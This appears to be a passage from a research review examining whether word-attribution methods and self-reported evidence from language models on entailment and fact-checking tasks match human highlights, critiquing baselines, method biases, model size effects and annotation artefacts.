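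The same three researchers looked for a cause in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*. Of their ten copies of DistilBERT, they analysed the one whose attributions varied least from the others'. They then examined each method's four top words per item, because people highlight about four. The paper plots the results as bar charts, but its chi-square statistics determine the following shares to the nearest percent:

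| Source of the four words | Stop words, such as "the" | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 1% |
| Plain gradient | 14% | 1% |
| Shapley approximation | 21% | 3% |
| LIME | 20% | 4% |
| Integrated gradients times input | 34% | 10% |
| Integrated gradients | 38% | 9% |
| Input-times-gradient | 40% | 11% |

All six methods explain the same network, so the differences between their results must come from the methods. Punctuation is also a poor clue to the label, since both sentences normally end in a full stop whatever the label.

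The researchers put the last three rows in one group and the other methods, including people, in a second. They found significant differences in 25 of 36 comparisons between the groups and in none within them. But the published statistics can be reproduced only by assuming that each method picked 100 words, when each picked nearly 40,000. The tests seem to have treated percentages as counts, which makes them far too likely to miss real differences. The gap between the groups is real, but the lack of significant differences within them is weak evidence that the methods in each group agree.

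These preferences can hide agreement between models and people. Only 49 percent of input-times-gradient's choices are neither stop words nor punctuation. Even if people had chosen all of those words, and the stop words and punctuation overlapped as much as their shares allow, the total overlap would be 70 percent (49 + 20 + 1), compared with 97 percent for LIME. If these preferences held for a model that relied on exactly the words people highlight, input-times-gradient would still make it appear to miss almost a third of them.

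The plain gradient, input-times-gradient, LIME and the Shapley approximation all selected at least part of the same 1,963 phrases made of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". The plain gradient picked the noun in 1,951 of them, and input-times-gradient picked the determiner in 899 of those. If a person highlighted "ships", the model would get credit under the plain gradient but often none under input-times-gradient.

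A preference for nouns can also raise agreement with human highlights even when the model doesn't treat the same words as evidence, because people mostly highlight content words. The plain gradient picks even fewer stop words than people do, which may explain part of its high agreement. An untrained BERT scores below chance, but that doesn't rule this out, because a pretrained network may respond more strongly to nouns whether or not they bear on the label.

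### Does it help to compare phrases?

If one method picks "the" and another picks "ships", counting this as disagreement seems harsh. The researchers therefore used a parser to group words into short phrases, and counted a phrase as selected if a method picked any word in it. They let the number of selected words vary by taking each word that scored above the average and above both its neighbours.

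Average agreement between methods was 0.61 for words and 0.69 for phrases, on a scale where 0.5 means no shared choices and 1 means identical choices. The researchers compare these scores with chance levels of 0.54 for words and 0.57 for phrases, and conclude that the methods agree more on phrases.

Those chance levels assume four selected words per item, but the methods selected between 4.5 and 7.3 on average. The paper also has a better baseline, which shuffles each method's own scores. Averaged over the six methods, this baseline is 0.58 for words and 0.66 for phrases, so the methods score about 0.03 above chance in both cases. Phrases raise the agreement score mainly because they are easier to match by chance, so grouping words doesn't reveal a match with human evidence that single words missed.

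### What the methods select when no word should matter

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested the methods on data that contain no evidence. They made three datasets, each with 10,000 randomly labelled sequences of 20 tokens. One mixes "table", "the" and full stops, another mixes full stops and commas, and the third puts a set of different punctuation marks in random order. They fine-tuned ten copies each of BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign that encodes word positions differently. As intended, all the models performed at about chance.

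The researchers then recorded the top-scoring token in each test sequence. Without any preference, it should fall equally often on every position and every type of token. To measure departures from this, they used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They calculated it in three ways:

- Bias-cons is the average distance between copies trained from different seeds.
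- Bias-agg is the distance between a method's results, pooled over the ten copies, and an even spread.
- Bias-attr is a method's average distance from the other methods on the same type of model.

These are the values of Bias-agg, averaged over the six methods:

| Tokens in the data | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
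| Full stop, comma | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off, because BERT has stronger position preferences and ModernBERT has stronger preferences for certain types of token. Two models are weak evidence for a trade-off, especially since they also differ in size and pretraining data, and the pattern hardly appears for full stops and commas. Showing that reducing one preference increases the other would require a series of models.

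For BERT, the position preference was mostly towards the end of the input. On entailment, this preference alone could raise agreement with people, as the high score of Tongloy and colleagues' last-to-first ranking suggests.

The preferences seem weaker when a model has learned something. In a second experiment, the researchers trained both models to recognise causal statements in three-sentence texts, where either all the sentences were causal or none was. They included every order of the sentences, so position carried no information. The models classified the texts almost perfectly, and the top-scoring words were spread fairly evenly over the three sentences, with only a slight lean towards the last one for BERT. The lean was stronger for texts without causal statements, which contain no obvious word for a method to select. The distances in this experiment aren't directly comparable to those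 in the table because there were three positions instead of 20.

### Models whose evidence is known

The plain gradient had the strongest position preference in most of the artificial tests, yet it did best in an experiment where the researchers knew which words BERT was using. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted invented tokens into film reviews and online comments. Depending on the dataset, the label was determined by a single token, by two tokens appearing together, or by the order of two tokens. Models trained on the altered data classified almost all of these texts correctly, while models trained on the original data got half of them right, so the models trained on the altered data must have used the inserted tokens.

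A good method should rank those tokens first. For BERT, the length of the gradient had a precision of 0.87 to 1.00 across nine combinations of dataset and rule, compared with 0.29 to 0.59 for input-times-gradient. Perhaps the gradient's positional bias matters mainly when no token has much effect on the output.

Small choices in the calculation mattered as much as the choice of method. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradient's entries instead of taking its length, precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. For integrated gradients, starting from mask tokens instead of zeros raised precision from 0.59 to 0.99 on film reviews with a single planted token. The results also don't carry over to other networks. On an LSTM, input-times-gradient found the single planted token every time.

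The plain gradient, which finds planted evidence in BERT, also has one of the highest agreement scores on e-SNLI. This supports the claim that BERT uses the words people highlight. The weak agreement of input-times-gradient in the DistilBERT study is probably due at least partly to the method.

Relying on a majority vote among attribution methods is also risky, because it would have discarded the method that worked best on BERT's planted evidence. Kamp, Bakker and Blok do suggest that a method that differs from the rest is more likely to be wrong, because the method with the highest Bias-attr for position also had the highest Bias-agg in all six combinations of model and dataset. That method was the plain gradient in five of the six.

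Attention weights did badly in a similar test. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. An LSTM with attention learned to classify the reviews with over 97 percent accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet articles received only 8.6 percent of the attention, little more than their 7.9 percent share of the words. An attribution method that favoured nouns would wrongly suggest that this model relied on what the reviews said about the beer.

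Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", which means first testing a method on a model that has to use a known feature. For entailment, that feature should link the two sentences. For example, a token in the premise could affect the label only when a certain token appears in the hypothesis. Neither team used sentence pairs, so a method that did well on their text data could still miss this kind of evidence.

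### Different seeds, and labels that depend on something missing

Training on the same data can also produce many different models. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) reported different word rankings for models that made the same predictions and differed only in their initial weights. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) found in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* that the size of this effect depends on what the model has to recognise.

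Researchers fine-tuned 200 copies of RoBERTa per dataset, changing only the random seed, and compared 100 equally accurate ones. In one dataset, every sentence had ten words, including either "John" or "James", and the name determined the label. Attributions were almost identical across the copies. The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The copies still classified every sentence correctly, but for that class the average correlation between one copy's attributions and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7. The highest attributions tended to be at the start and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

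Neutral pairs in SNLI and unsettled claims in FEVER resemble that second class, because the label depends on something the premise or evidence doesn't say. Attributions for these items may therefore vary more between seeds and drift towards the hypothesis at the end of the input, where a neutral e-SNLI pair has all its highlights. Reporting agreement separately for each label, with the spread over several seeds, would reveal both problems. The DistilBERT study analysed the most typical of ten copies, which is reasonable for comparing methods but leaves out that spread.

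### Removal tests as a check

If two methods disagree, researchers can compare them with a removal test. The test doesn't depend on human highlights, but it only works if the model has learned something. On the random punctuation data, the removal scores (sufficiency and comprehensiveness) were close to zero for all six methods, so they didn't reveal the plain gradient's strong position preference in BERT.

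The tests can also contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity (the error when attribution scores are used to predict how the output changes) can each reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations. Researchers therefore need to decide beforehand whether they want words that are sufficient for the prediction or words that are necessary for it.

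Training can at least make inputs with missing words less unusual for the model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models (2023)* describes fine-tuning on a mixture of complete and partly masked texts. When every word was masked, models fine-tuned in the ordinary way did worse than always guessing the most common label, while models trained with masking did not. Training with masking didn't reduce accuracy on complete texts. But it may also change which words a model relies on, so results from such a model may not apply to the ordinary fine-tuned models in SpanEx.

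## Do fine-tuning, accuracy and model size bring models closer to people?

When researchers follow one model through fine-tuning on e-SNLI and score the words with gradients, its evidence moves closer to people's as it gets better at the task. This is what we would expect if the model learns from the labels which words matter. But among models that have finished training, the more accurate ones don't reliably agree with people more, and the larger ones often agree less. The results are different again when researchers ask a model to list its own evidence.

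### Three models before and after fine-tuning

Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They scored words with the plain gradient and with input-times-gradient, and measured how much the scores overlapped with human highlights before and after fine-tuning.

On e-SNLI, the gradient-based scores had an F1 of about 35 to 46 percent before fine-tuning and 43 to 50 percent afterwards, against a random baseline of 26.54 percent. On FEVER, the fine-tuned models reached only 36 to 40 percent, against a random baseline of 33.90 percent. Corrected for chance, the scores after fine-tuning are 0.22 to 0.32 on e-SNLI and 0.03 to 0.09 on FEVER, where the highlights are probably whole sentences.

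On e-SNLI, the models were hardly more accurate than guessing before fine-tuning and tended to give the same label whatever the input. In one example, Llama-2 wrongly answered "entailment", and input-times-gradient attributed the answer mostly to the word "entailment" in the instructions. Yet the gradient-based scores for the two sentences already matched the human highlights well above chance, so much of the final agreement existed before the models could do the task.

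After fine-tuning, the attributions depended less on a few words of the prompt. In the examples that Fayyaz and colleagues print, input-times-gradient now highlighted "dog" and "cat" in one pair and "grazes" and "touching" in another. People had highlighted the same words, although the model was trained only on labels.

Fine-tuning changed the removal test results much more than the overlap scores, which rose only modestly. Before fine-tuning, masking the highlighted words hardly affected Mistral's and Llama-2's answers on e-SNLI. Afterwards, it changed about half of them, nearly twice as many as masking random words did. An overlap score that is already high when a model ignores its input is a poor measure of what the model has learned.

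Fayyaz and colleagues also checked whether overlap rises with accuracy from one epoch to the next. For one model on e-SNLI, the correlation between accuracy and gradient-based overlap was 0.98. This isn't strong evidence that getting better at the task brings a model closer to people, because a training run has only about ten epochs, and they aren't independent. If a model jumps on both measures in the first epoch and then barely changes, that single jump is enough to bring the correlation close to 1. Anything else that rises early in training, such as the model's confidence, would correlate with overlap just as well.

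### Eight models on items written to fool a model

Prasad and colleagues compared different models instead of different stages of training. They used Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset for which people wrote hypotheses meant to fool a model. Whenever the model was fooled, the writer explained why the correct label was right and why the model might have got it wrong. The researchers preferred ANLI to e-SNLI, whose explanations cover only the correct label.

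The researchers tested the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA (a related transformer), an LSTM, and a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. They trained all eight on a mixture of SNLI, ANLI, a third entailment dataset and a version of FEVER recast as entailment. They then scored each input word with integrated gradients and dropped the sign of each score, because the explanations mix reasons for the right answer with reasons for the wrong one.

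The explanations are sentences, so the researchers needed a way to turn them into scores for the input words. They tried three:

- Word overlap gives an input word a 1 if the explanation mentions it and it isn't a stop word, and a 0 otherwise.
- For the model-based scores, they trained another network of the same type to read the explanation along with the sentences. It predicted the label and whether the explanation belonged to that item. They then used its integrated gradients.
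- For the expert scores, three of the researchers read each explanation and marked the words they thought its writer considered important. A word's score is the share of the three who marked it.

For each item, they correlated these human-derived scores with the model's own. They then did the same with an explanation written for a different item, and took the difference:

alignment = tanh( average of [ arctanh(r with its own explanation) − arctanh(r with a borrowed explanation) ] )

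Here r is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The arctanh function makes correlations easier to average, and tanh converts the result back. These are the results, with models of the same family next to each other:

| Model | Accuracy on ANLI (%) | Word overlap | Model-based | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 48.0 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| BERT large | 49.2 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa base | 50.5 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
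| RoBERTa large | 55.4 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA base | 52.3 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| ELECTRA large | 58.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| LSTM | 40.0 | 0.12 | under 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Bag of words | 35.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The expert column covers 60 items that every model got wrong. The other two columns cover all the items that the given model got wrong, and the researchers got nearly identical results for these columns using only the 60 shared items.

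BERT base scored highest by all three methods, and each base model scored higher than its large version. Regressions that allowed for differences between items and model families confirmed the effect of size. But small size alone doesn't guarantee a high score, since the bag-of-words model scored close to zero.

The link with accuracy is weaker. Across all the models, accuracy and the expert scores had a correlation of 0.42, but that was due to the bag-of-words model, which did badly on both. Without that model, the correlation was −0.04, and the other two methods gave −0.09 and 0.04. The researchers also found no significant correlation with accuracy on HANS, a test set on which simple word-matching rules give wrong answers.

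Accuracy may even be negatively related to the expert score, since the correlation between them is −0.83 across the six transformers in the table. But six models is a small sample, and every large version is also more accurate than its base version, so the table can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of size. The LSTM doesn't fit the pattern, because it was far less accurate than any transformer and still scored higher than all three large ones.

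### Doubts about the size effect

The borrowed explanations don't fully control for a preference for content words, because an explanation of another item will mention few of the words in this one. Suppose an input has 50 words, 25 of them content words, and its own explanation mentions 8 of the content words while the borrowed explanation mentions 1. A model that gives every content word the same importance and every function word none, without comparing the two texts at all, would have a correlation of 0.44 with the input's own explanation and 0.14 with the borrowed one. By the formula above, its alignment would be 0.31, which is higher than BERT base's on word overlap.

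So the base models may score higher only because integrated gradients put more weight on content words for them than for the large models. The method is known to select many stop words, which made up more than a third of the words it selected on DistilBERT. If it selects them more often for large models than for small ones, large models will appear less human whatever evidence they use. Prasad and colleagues used no other attribution method, though they point out that theirs could be swapped for another.

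The methods for scoring explanations also agree poorly with one another. The word-overlap scores had a rank correlation of just 0.24 with the experts' scores, and the model-based scores had one of 0.14. The model-based column also compares each model with a different reference, another network of the same type. These references differed in quality: the explanation-reading version of BERT base was 45 percent accurate, while that of ELECTRA large was 75 percent accurate. The expert column is the most credible of the three, but it covers only 60 items.

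In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) found a similar effect of model size on other tasks. They fine-tuned 16 transformers on two sentiment datasets and one of common-sense questions, and collected new highlights from people of different ages and ethnicities. Unlike the e-SNLI workers, these people chose the label themselves before marking their evidence. The researchers scored words by attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, and by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network.

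With attention rollout, larger models' attributions matched human highlights significantly less closely on all three datasets. With relevance propagation, the decline was significant on only one sentiment dataset, and on the common-sense questions larger models matched the highlights significantly more closely. Whether larger models match people more or less closely therefore depends on the attribution method, even for the same models and highlights.

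A more basic problem with these scores is that the paper doesn't compare them with a random baseline. On average, people marked 30 to 33 percent of the words, and the researchers selected the same share for each model, so choosing words at random should give an F1 of roughly 0.3. With relevance propagation, the 16 models averaged 0.29. If the typical model is no better than chance, a trend among the models may reflect something other than how well they find the evidence, such as how much of the relevance score goes to punctuation.

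Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also report that distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, agree with people more. Of the four they list, a distilled RoBERTa scored 0.36 and a small MiniLM 0.31. The other two scored 0.29 and 0.27, no better than the overall average, so the finding depends mostly on one model.

### Why accuracy seems to matter in one study and not the other

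Fayyaz and colleagues found that overlap rose with accuracy during one model's training, and Prasad and colleagues found no reliable link across finished models. These results don't conflict because they come from different comparisons. A model that goes from guessing to doing the task has to start using the sentences, and the words people highlight are among the useful ones. ELECTRA large and BERT base had both already made that change, so the ten-point difference in their accuracy could come from better use of the same words, from rare vocabulary, or from patterns that people don't notice.

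The choice of items may matter even more. Fayyaz's group scored all the test items, while Prasad's group scored only those the model got wrong. Suppose a model's overlap with people is always 0.5 on items it gets right and 0.3 on items it gets wrong. Its average overlap would be 0.40 at 50 percent accuracy and 0.48 at 90 percent accuracy. A researcher who looked only at errors would record 0.30 both times and conclude that accuracy makes no difference.

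Errors are also an odd place to look for shared reasoning, since the model and the person gave different answers on every one of those items. Prasad and colleagues used them because ANLI has explanations only for items that a model got wrong, and they suggest collecting explanations for correct answers too. For e-SNLI, the overlap scores could be split by whether the model was right at each epoch, without collecting new data. This would show whether a model's evidence becomes more human as it learns or whether it just gets more of the easy items right.

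### Asking the model for a list

If a model can follow instructions, researchers can also find its evidence by asking for it. Fayyaz and colleagues gave each model the two sentences and the correct label and asked for the most important words. Some versions of the prompt also included the number of words the person had marked.

In the first version of their paper, they concluded that these prompted lists agreed with people better than attribution scores did. In the October 2024 revision, they reversed the ranking. The original numbers show that the first conclusion was shaky for entailment. This table gives the best F1 score of each kind when the number of words matched the person's, before fine-tuning:

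| Model | e-SNLI, attribution | e-SNLI, prompted list | Biographies, attribution | Biographies, prompted list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 46.07 | 46.97 | 41.01 | 48.43 |
| Llama-2 | 48.69 | 50.93 | 41.49 | 52.23 |
| Llama-3 | 44.76 | 44.65 | 39.48 | 58.85 |

On e-SNLI, the two scored almost the same. Prompting did clearly better only on the other dataset, 100 short biographies from which the model had to guess which of five professions, such as nurse or surgeon, the person had. For that task, a model can easily list words such as "surgical" whether or not it used them to make its guess.

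In the revision, the researchers added FEVER, increased training from five epochs to ten, and dropped the longer prompt, which had asked for words that captured the reasoning behind the label. They also reordered the text they used for attribution. The instructions originally came before the two sentences, so the sentences came right before the answer. In the revision, the instructions come between the sentences and the answer.

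The new order may have mattered a lot for attention. Without fine-tuning, Llama-2's attention weights scored 48.69 on e-SNLI in the first version and 31.7 in the revision. The gradient-based scores stayed in about the same range, 37 to 46 and then 35 to 46. Attention often favours nearby words, and in the original order the nearest sentence was the hypothesis, where people mark much of their evidence. Some of the early agreement with people may have been due only to the sentence order.

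Since the gradient-based scores before fine-tuning hardly changed, they can't explain the reversal on their own. The new prompts, the longer training and FEVER are more likely causes, but the researchers changed all three at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

### Whether fine-tuning improves the lists

In the first version's results for Llama-2 on e-SNLI, fine-tuning raised the overlap of the gradient-based scores by 8 to 9 points, but the overlap of the prompted lists of matching length changed by −0.35 points with one prompt and +2.09 with the other. This makes sense if training on labels changes which words affect the answer without teaching the model to report them.

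*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) reports a newer result that points the other way. A model was fine-tuned on verdicts alone, with no evidence in its training prompts, and then had to cite its evidence in a test. On 1,188 entailment and contradiction items, the F1 between its citations and the passages people had marked rose from 0.493 before fine-tuning to 0.564 after. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on a filtered selection of its own answers, reached a similar F1 of 0.556.

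The difference may be partly due to citation length, which could vary in the 2026 experiment. A model that must cite exactly as many words as the person did can't improve by citing more. Recall rose from 0.351 to 0.415, so the fine-tuned model recovered more of what people had marked. But precision also rose, from 0.830 to 0.882, which longer citations alone would not explain. At least in this experiment, learning the verdicts helped the model find the evidence people would cite.

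### Whether the lists reflect what the model used

A list can match people's highlights and still be wrong about the model. Fayyaz and colleagues tested this by masking the listed words and counting how many answers changed. These are the percentages for e-SNLI in the first version, after five epochs of fine-tuning and with the same maximum number of masked words in each row:

| Words masked | Mistral | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
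|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted lists | 37 to 40 | 50 to 55 | 47 to 51 |
| Gradient-based scores | 45 to 53 | 53 to 55 | 55 to 56 |
| Human highlights | 50 | 60 | 62 |
| Random words | 33 | 45 | 37 |

Masking the words a model had listed changed more of its answers than masking random words, so the lists contain some information about the model. But for all three models, masking the words that crowd workers had highlighted changed even more answers, although the workers had never seen these models. This is presumably because the workers had found words that settle the label, which an accurate model has to use, while the models were poor at listing such words.

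Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, which they had not fine-tuned, to list the evidence in film reviews and in news articles about forced labour. The models' lists were at least as faithful as human highlights, and better than attribution scores at finding the first few words that mattered.

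The way the researchers ordered the words probably explains much of this. A list doesn't rank its words, so they tested the candidates by masking them and put first those that lowered the model's probability most. They then measured how quickly the probability fell as words were masked in that order. The lists' order was therefore chosen to do well on the test, while the order for the attribution methods came from their own scores. When the researchers masked the listed words in random order, the early drop was much smaller.

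Scoring the whole prompt also weakened the attribution scores, because the highest values often went to technical markers, such as the one that opens the text. These markers matter for the network's internal processing but aren't evidence for anything. Fayyaz's group masked only words from the input sentences, so their comparison is more relevant to our question about entailment.

### How close the lists come to human evidence

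In the first version of their paper, Fayyaz and colleagues also asked two OpenAI models to list the words that counted as evidence. GPT-4 Turbo agreed best with people on e-SNLI, with an F1 of 47 percent when it chose the number of words itself and about 56 percent when given the number the person had marked. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached about 44 percent when also given the number, no better than the much smaller open models.

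People do considerably better. In *LiTEx* (2025), two new annotators highlighted words in 201 e-SNLI items, and their overlap with the original highlights was 0.66 and 0.71. Overlap here is the number of words both people marked divided by the number either marked. The equivalent F1 scores are roughly 0.79 and 0.83. The new annotators had an advantage because they could read the original written explanations, in which e-SNLI required workers to reuse the words they had highlighted.

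Some of GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes reflect the annotation rules more than its reasoning. In one pair, the premise has Asian individuals taking pictures and the hypothesis has Asians playing soccer. People highlighted "taking", "pictures", "play" and "soccer". GPT-4 Turbo listed the same words, but with "Asian" in place of "taking". The e-SNLI instructions had steered workers away from what the two sentences share, but the prompt didn't mention this. On the pair with five children and ten children, though, GPT-4 Turbo listed "children" and "ten" but left out "five", which is half of the contradiction.

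To study fact verification, Brandl and Eberle collected human highlights for 104 climate claims, each with five passages from Wikipedia, and asked the models which words supported or contradicted the claim. The kappa between models and people was 0.12 to 0.24, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for most of the English film reviews. But the three annotators agreed with one another at only 0.36 on the climate claims, so there was little shared human judgment for a model to match. Many of the claims are vague, such as the claim that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or period given.

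Accuracy was again a poor predictor of agreement with people. On the news articles, Gemma was one of the two models that agreed most with people about the evidence, but it was often among the worst at deciding whether an article contained signs of forced labour.

Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, got more encouraging results on Czech and Slovak. They paired 186 claims from online comments with relevant documents and had two people mark the smallest pieces of text that settled each claim. They asked models with 4 billion to 685 billion parameters to copy the smallest pieces that supported the claim.

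The researchers compared two sets of pieces by removing stop words and matching each piece in one set with at most one in the other to maximize total F1. The two annotators had an average F1 of 48 percent with each other. Two medium-sized models, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion, reached 56 and 55 percent against one of the two sets of annotations.

The baselines in this study are better than usual. One marks every piece of text that repeats words from the claim, and another picks random pieces, matching the number and length of those a person marked. All the baselines scored under 18 percent. Because the researchers removed stop words before scoring, the random pieces were in effect compared on their content words. The models therefore did more than pick out content words or match the claim. The e-SNLI comparisons mostly can't show this.

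It's less clear that the models agreed with people better than people agreed with each other. Models often failed to copy the text exactly, and the researchers left those answers out of the scores. Mixtral's answers were invalid for 61.8 percent of the items. Jarolím and colleagues acknowledge that the missing items may be the harder ones, and the 48 percent figure for people includes them. All the models also agreed better with one set of annotations than with the other, and the scores of 55 and 56 come from that set. A fair comparison would score people and models on the same items.

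Agreement with the annotators rose from small to medium-sized models, but neither the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss nor the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 did better than the medium-sized ones. The researchers gave each model the higher of its scores against the two annotators, which raises every score but shouldn't favour any particular size. The two annotators agree with each other at only 48 percent, so even a good model may have little room to improve on these data.

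These results show what evidence models can find when asked, but not what they use when they only give a verdict, because Jarolím's group didn't mask the extracted text to see whether the verdict would change.

The transformers studied by Prasad's and Thorn Jakobsen's groups are tiny by current standards, and even GPT-4 Turbo is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. We can't predict how those newer models would behave from a decline in agreement between BERT base and BERT large. Outside researchers also can't compute gradients for them, because their developers keep the weights private. Researchers can still ask such a model to name the words it used as evidence, mask either those words or the ones people marked, and compare how often the answer changes in each case.

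## Does agreement reflect shared reasoning or surface correlation?

A model that relies on the same words as a person shares that person's reasoning only if it also combines the words in the same way. It may instead combine them in another way that usually gives the same answer. These two cases are hard to tell apart on ordinary items, but rearranging the words distinguishes them, because a model that combines words as a person does should change its answer whenever the person would. Most comparisons so far tested items in their original form or with words removed, so they support shared reasoning only indirectly.

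### The case for shared reasoning

The SpanEx models depended most on the relations a person would expect, such as antonyms for contradictions, and they depended more on phrase pairs that more annotators had chosen. In experiments by Fayyaz and colleagues, masking highlighted words changed far more of the fine-tuned models' answers than masking random words did.

All of these results have weaknesses, but no single weakness explains them all. A general preference for nouns and verbs, for example, wouldn't make antonyms matter more than synonyms. The results all follow if the models compare the two texts roughly as people do, whereas attributing them to surface correlation requires a separate explanation for each.

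Sentences without gaps also provide some evidence. Zang and Liu (2024), in *Explanation based Bias Decoupling Regularization for Natural Language Inference*, replaced words with near-synonyms instead of removing them, and sorted the words by whether they appeared in the written e-SNLI explanation. In one item, the premise has a girl playing a violin along with a group of people, and the hypothesis has a girl washing a load of laundry. The explanation is that the girl can't play a violin and wash laundry at once. It includes "girl", which appears in both sentences, and "violin" and "laundry", which each appear in only one, but leaves out "along" and "group".

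Replacing words that the human explanation left out hardly affected the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT. Replacing words from the explanation lowered it, especially when the two sentences didn't share those words. Broken grammar probably doesn't explain the drop, but its meaning is less clear. A true synonym shouldn't change anyone's answer, but some of the replacements came from word vectors, which often place opposites such as "man" and "woman" close together, so the correct label may sometimes have changed. BERT evidently depends on the words that people use to explain the label, but the experiment doesn't show how it relates them.

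### When a few words decide the label

On many items, an accurate model has little choice about which words to use. The claim that Natasha Lyonne was born in 1995 is false because the evidence gives 1979, so a model that uses the evidence correctly has to rely on those two years. One model might compare them as dates, while another might only detect that the claim contains a number missing from the evidence. Both would match the annotators perfectly because getting the item right depends on those years.

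But accuracy doesn't always require the decisive words, because the datasets contain shortcuts to the label. If a model could have used a shortcut but used the decisive words anyway, its agreement with humans is informative. How informative depends on how well the shortcuts predict the label and whether trained models use them.

### Hypotheses that reveal their own label

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues described the best-known way that surface correlations get into a dataset. Crowd workers who write many hypotheses fall into habits. To contradict a caption, they often add a negation or say that someone is sleeping. To write a neutral hypothesis, they add a detail or a purpose, and to write an entailed one, they replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The resulting patterns, called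 annotation artefacts, allowed a classifier to predict most of SNLI's labels without seeing the premise. FEVER's claims may contain similar patterns, since annotators produced many of them by altering other claims.

However, a successful hypothesis-only model proves only that the cue exists in the data. A model that sees both sentences may not rely on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa. A copy trained on SNLI hypotheses alone was 70 percent accurate, and one trained on both sentences was 91 percent accurate. They then selected items that the hypothesis-only copy or a simple model based on short word sequences had labeled correctly, and rewrote the premises so that the correct labels changed.

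In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking the ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the middle of the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis. The hypothesis is the same in both versions, so any cue in it still points to the old label, contradiction.

These are the accuracies of the RoBERTa that saw both sentences, with 50 edited items for each change of label:

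| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa's average is 73 percent. A second person, who labelled the items without seeing either label, agreed with the intended ones at a kappa of 0.78. With three equally common labels, that means agreement on about 85 percent of items, so RoBERTa's average was not far below the second person's. The task also required the information that the Sahara is a desert, which a count of shared words can't provide.

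The low figure for neutral items that became entailments may be due to an artefact. An added detail in the hypothesis suggests "neutral" regardless of the premise. But these items may also be harder for a reader who does use the premise, because the premise must now guarantee every detail of the hypothesis.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea and applied it to ten datasets. They replaced each premise with one from another item, which almost always makes "neutral" the right answer, and counted how often a model changed its original prediction of entailment or contradiction. Models didn't always rely on the cues that a hypothesis-only classifier could exploit, and how much they did depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 used the whole input less when its prompt contained more solved examples,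 even though its accuracy on the ordinary test rose.

The results of Zang and Liu give a rough idea of how much the artefacts help on SNLI. Their BERT was 90.1 percent accurate on the whole test set and 79.4 percent accurate on SNLI-hard, the roughly one-third of items that the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues got wrong. That implies about 95 percent accuracy on the other items, so its error rate was roughly four times as high on the hard ones. Some of that gap may exist because the hard items are subtler. But a model that merely copied the classifier's guesses would have got all of them wrong, so BERT must usually have been using the premise.

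The reply to the first objection therefore mostly holds. The models could have taken the easier route of ignoring the premise, but they used it on most items. However, replacing the premise with an unrelated one can't show how a model uses it. When Elazar and colleagues pair the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around" with the premise "The dog barked", a model that only counts shared words will also change its answer, because the two sentences have almost no words in common.

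### Agreement in models that can't do the task

Fayyaz and colleagues also tested the models before fine-tuning. The models' gradient-based scores already overlapped with e-SNLI highlights more than expected by chance, although their accuracy was close to guessing. Llama-2 and Llama-3 answered "entailment" for more than 80 percent of the items. Successful reasoning about the items can't have produced that overlap. The most likely cause is that a language model's output is more sensitive to content words than to words like "the", and people mostly highlight content words. Much of the agreement in the fine-tuned models may have the same cause.

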